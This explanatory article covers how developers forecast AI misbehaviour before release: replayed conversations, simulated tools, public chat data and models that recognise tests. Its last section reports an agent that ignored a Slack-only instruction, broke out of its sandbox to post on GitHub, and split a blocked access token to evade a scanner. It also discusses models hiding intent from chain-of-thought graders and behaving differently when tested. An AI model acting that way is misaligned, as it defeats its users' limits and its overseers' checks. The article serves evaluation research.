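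Developers can also use the predecessor's conversations to check the simulation before release, because the predecessor's real rates are already known. For GPT-5.5, the environment's median error was a factor of 1.2. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, with 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. OpenAI tested changes at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so for every ten categories with no real change, one would be expected to show a significant change by chance. OpenAI also acknowledges that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much since then.

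### Graders and rare behaviours

The check after release applies the same grader to both sets of replies, so it can miss errors that affect both equally. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both simulation and real use, the two rates can agree perfectly at half the true value. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports. The graders for misaligned conduct read the model's chain of thought, so they work less well if a model stops writing down what it intends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, its flagship since September 2026, is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. A lower count of misbehaviour could then partly reflect a chain of thought that reveals less.

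A simulation can reveal a new kind of misbehaviour only if that misbehaviour is common enough to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They used this rate as their detection threshold, and the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new misbehaviour above it.

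That audit came after release and used a large sample. With the 200,000 conversations available from an earlier model, the same rule gives a threshold of about 10 per 100,000, which is higher than the real rates of several behaviours on the list. OpenAI's post gives a lower floor for measuring a behaviour, 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate would not appear in 37% of samples of 200,000 messages. Estimating the rates of much rarer failures requires deliberately skewed samples with importance weights, or the tail extrapolation described earlier.

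So far, little evidence supports the assumption that the audit detects every tenfold occurrence. Williams and colleagues know of only one new misalignment in this ChatGPT traffic, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Their audit of a retrospective simulation found it, but the behaviour was fairly common.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A chat reply may need no tools, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. The developer can't let an unreleased model repeat old tasks on live systems, because it might delete or leak something, which is the kind of harm the test is meant to forecast. The developer can seldom rebuild every outside system as it was when the task was first run.

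Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses. They gave it four aids:

- the original task record, so that an identical command gets the identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past commands and responses
- read-only access to network services

The test used about 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and a second copy of GPT-5.4 tried to distinguish real from simulated versions of the last turn. It mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs at first and in 49.5% with all four aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

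This shows that GPT-5.4 could not tell the difference, but not that the candidate will behave the same. As more direct evidence, OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the error bars of the real rates. The original record helps less when the candidate acts very differently from the model in the record, so the simulation is probably least realistic for the models that differ most from their predecessors.

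OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and counted about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Public conversations from WildChat

OpenAI's own graders produced all the real rates in these studies from the company's private records, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. Outsiders can still run the simulation on public conversations, such as those in WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, collected by giving users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats.

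Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The simulation picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but would not be much use for a decision about a single behaviour. Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned conduct from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

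*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) is a longer analysis covering five models and 19 behaviours. The correlation between the logarithms of simulated and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the old conversations at about the same rate as in real use, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could hardly have shown it.

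Errors were far larger, by a factor of about 37 on average, for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. A few extreme ratios can dominate such an average, but one would expect larger errors for these behaviours given the data. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% of them the user only said hello. In the terms of the robot example, the log poorly covers the states in which these failures happen.

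Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge replies by 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, a tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and their rankings on WildChat and Petri had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about how models behave in dangerous situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as overconfidence. The ranking can't distinguish between these explanations.

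### Models that recognise a test

Replayed conversations also have an advantage over written tests because models seldom recognise them as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations that it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of the test cases as tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.02%, a hundredth of its rate in use. Adding more test cases would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

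Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model, in a fresh conversation, whether a transcript came from a test. They searched its chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also searched for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it is overseen or graded.

| Source | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
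|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Alignment tests | 98.9–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | None found | 0.84% or more |

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, and all three simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Many of the written tests were recognizable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. In this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new candidate has to continue conversations in which the earlier replies came from another model, and it might detect that they are not its own.

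In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests. The models rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Among real conversations, the model that had written the conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it looked. Replacing up to the last nine messages did not remove this effect. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using conversations from the same model family as the one being tested, as OpenAI did. An outsider who replays old ChatGPT conversations with another company's model can't follow that advice.

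The UK AI Security Institute tried to make written tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated the coding agent Claude Code and had it repeat ordinary tasks from the institute's own use. Models were poor at distinguishing these simulated sessions from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the tasks gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model rated the sessions as more test-like than real use.

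Models seldom get high-stakes tasks in real use, so the task itself is a clue that they are being tested, however realistic the rest of the test is. Replayed conversations avoid this clue mainly because they contain almost no such tasks, so they can't show what a model would do if given one. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of four models, but they note that a model might sabotage only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. In 36.3% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted when it could reason first, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

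A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that recognition sometimes does change behaviour. In tests for scheming, explicit reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. Li and colleagues point out that a model can also misbehave more in a test because it thinks that a simulated action has no consequences.

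Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a lower limit on how often they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and the classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones in all six. Developers still find the count useful for comparing sources of prompts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam mentioned tests about as often in its safety evaluations as in real use, except when someone was trying to get round its safeguards. Transformer, a news outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research thought this made its own tests less informative.

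### An agent that kept trying

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that the company's tests before deployment had not captured and that led it to pause access.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest for training a small language model quickly. Its users had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on the public site GitHub. A sandbox cut the model off from outside systems. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and made the submission. In another case, when a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, the model split the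 token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running.

A short test would have missed the escape from the sandbox. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a way out in every ten minutes of trying. It would escape in about 3% of half-hour tests and about 76% of day-long runs. A tester therefore has to match the length of deployment runs as well as their tasks and tools. The disguised token could get past a grader that judges steps separately, since each step can look harmless on its own.

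OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity. The replays did not always lead to the same action, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. Because OpenAI chose situations in which the model had already misbehaved, the replays cannot be used to estimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary work.

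OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the following weeks. It does not say how many tasks the model completed in that time, so outsiders can't use the 3/n rule to bound the rate of serious incidents.
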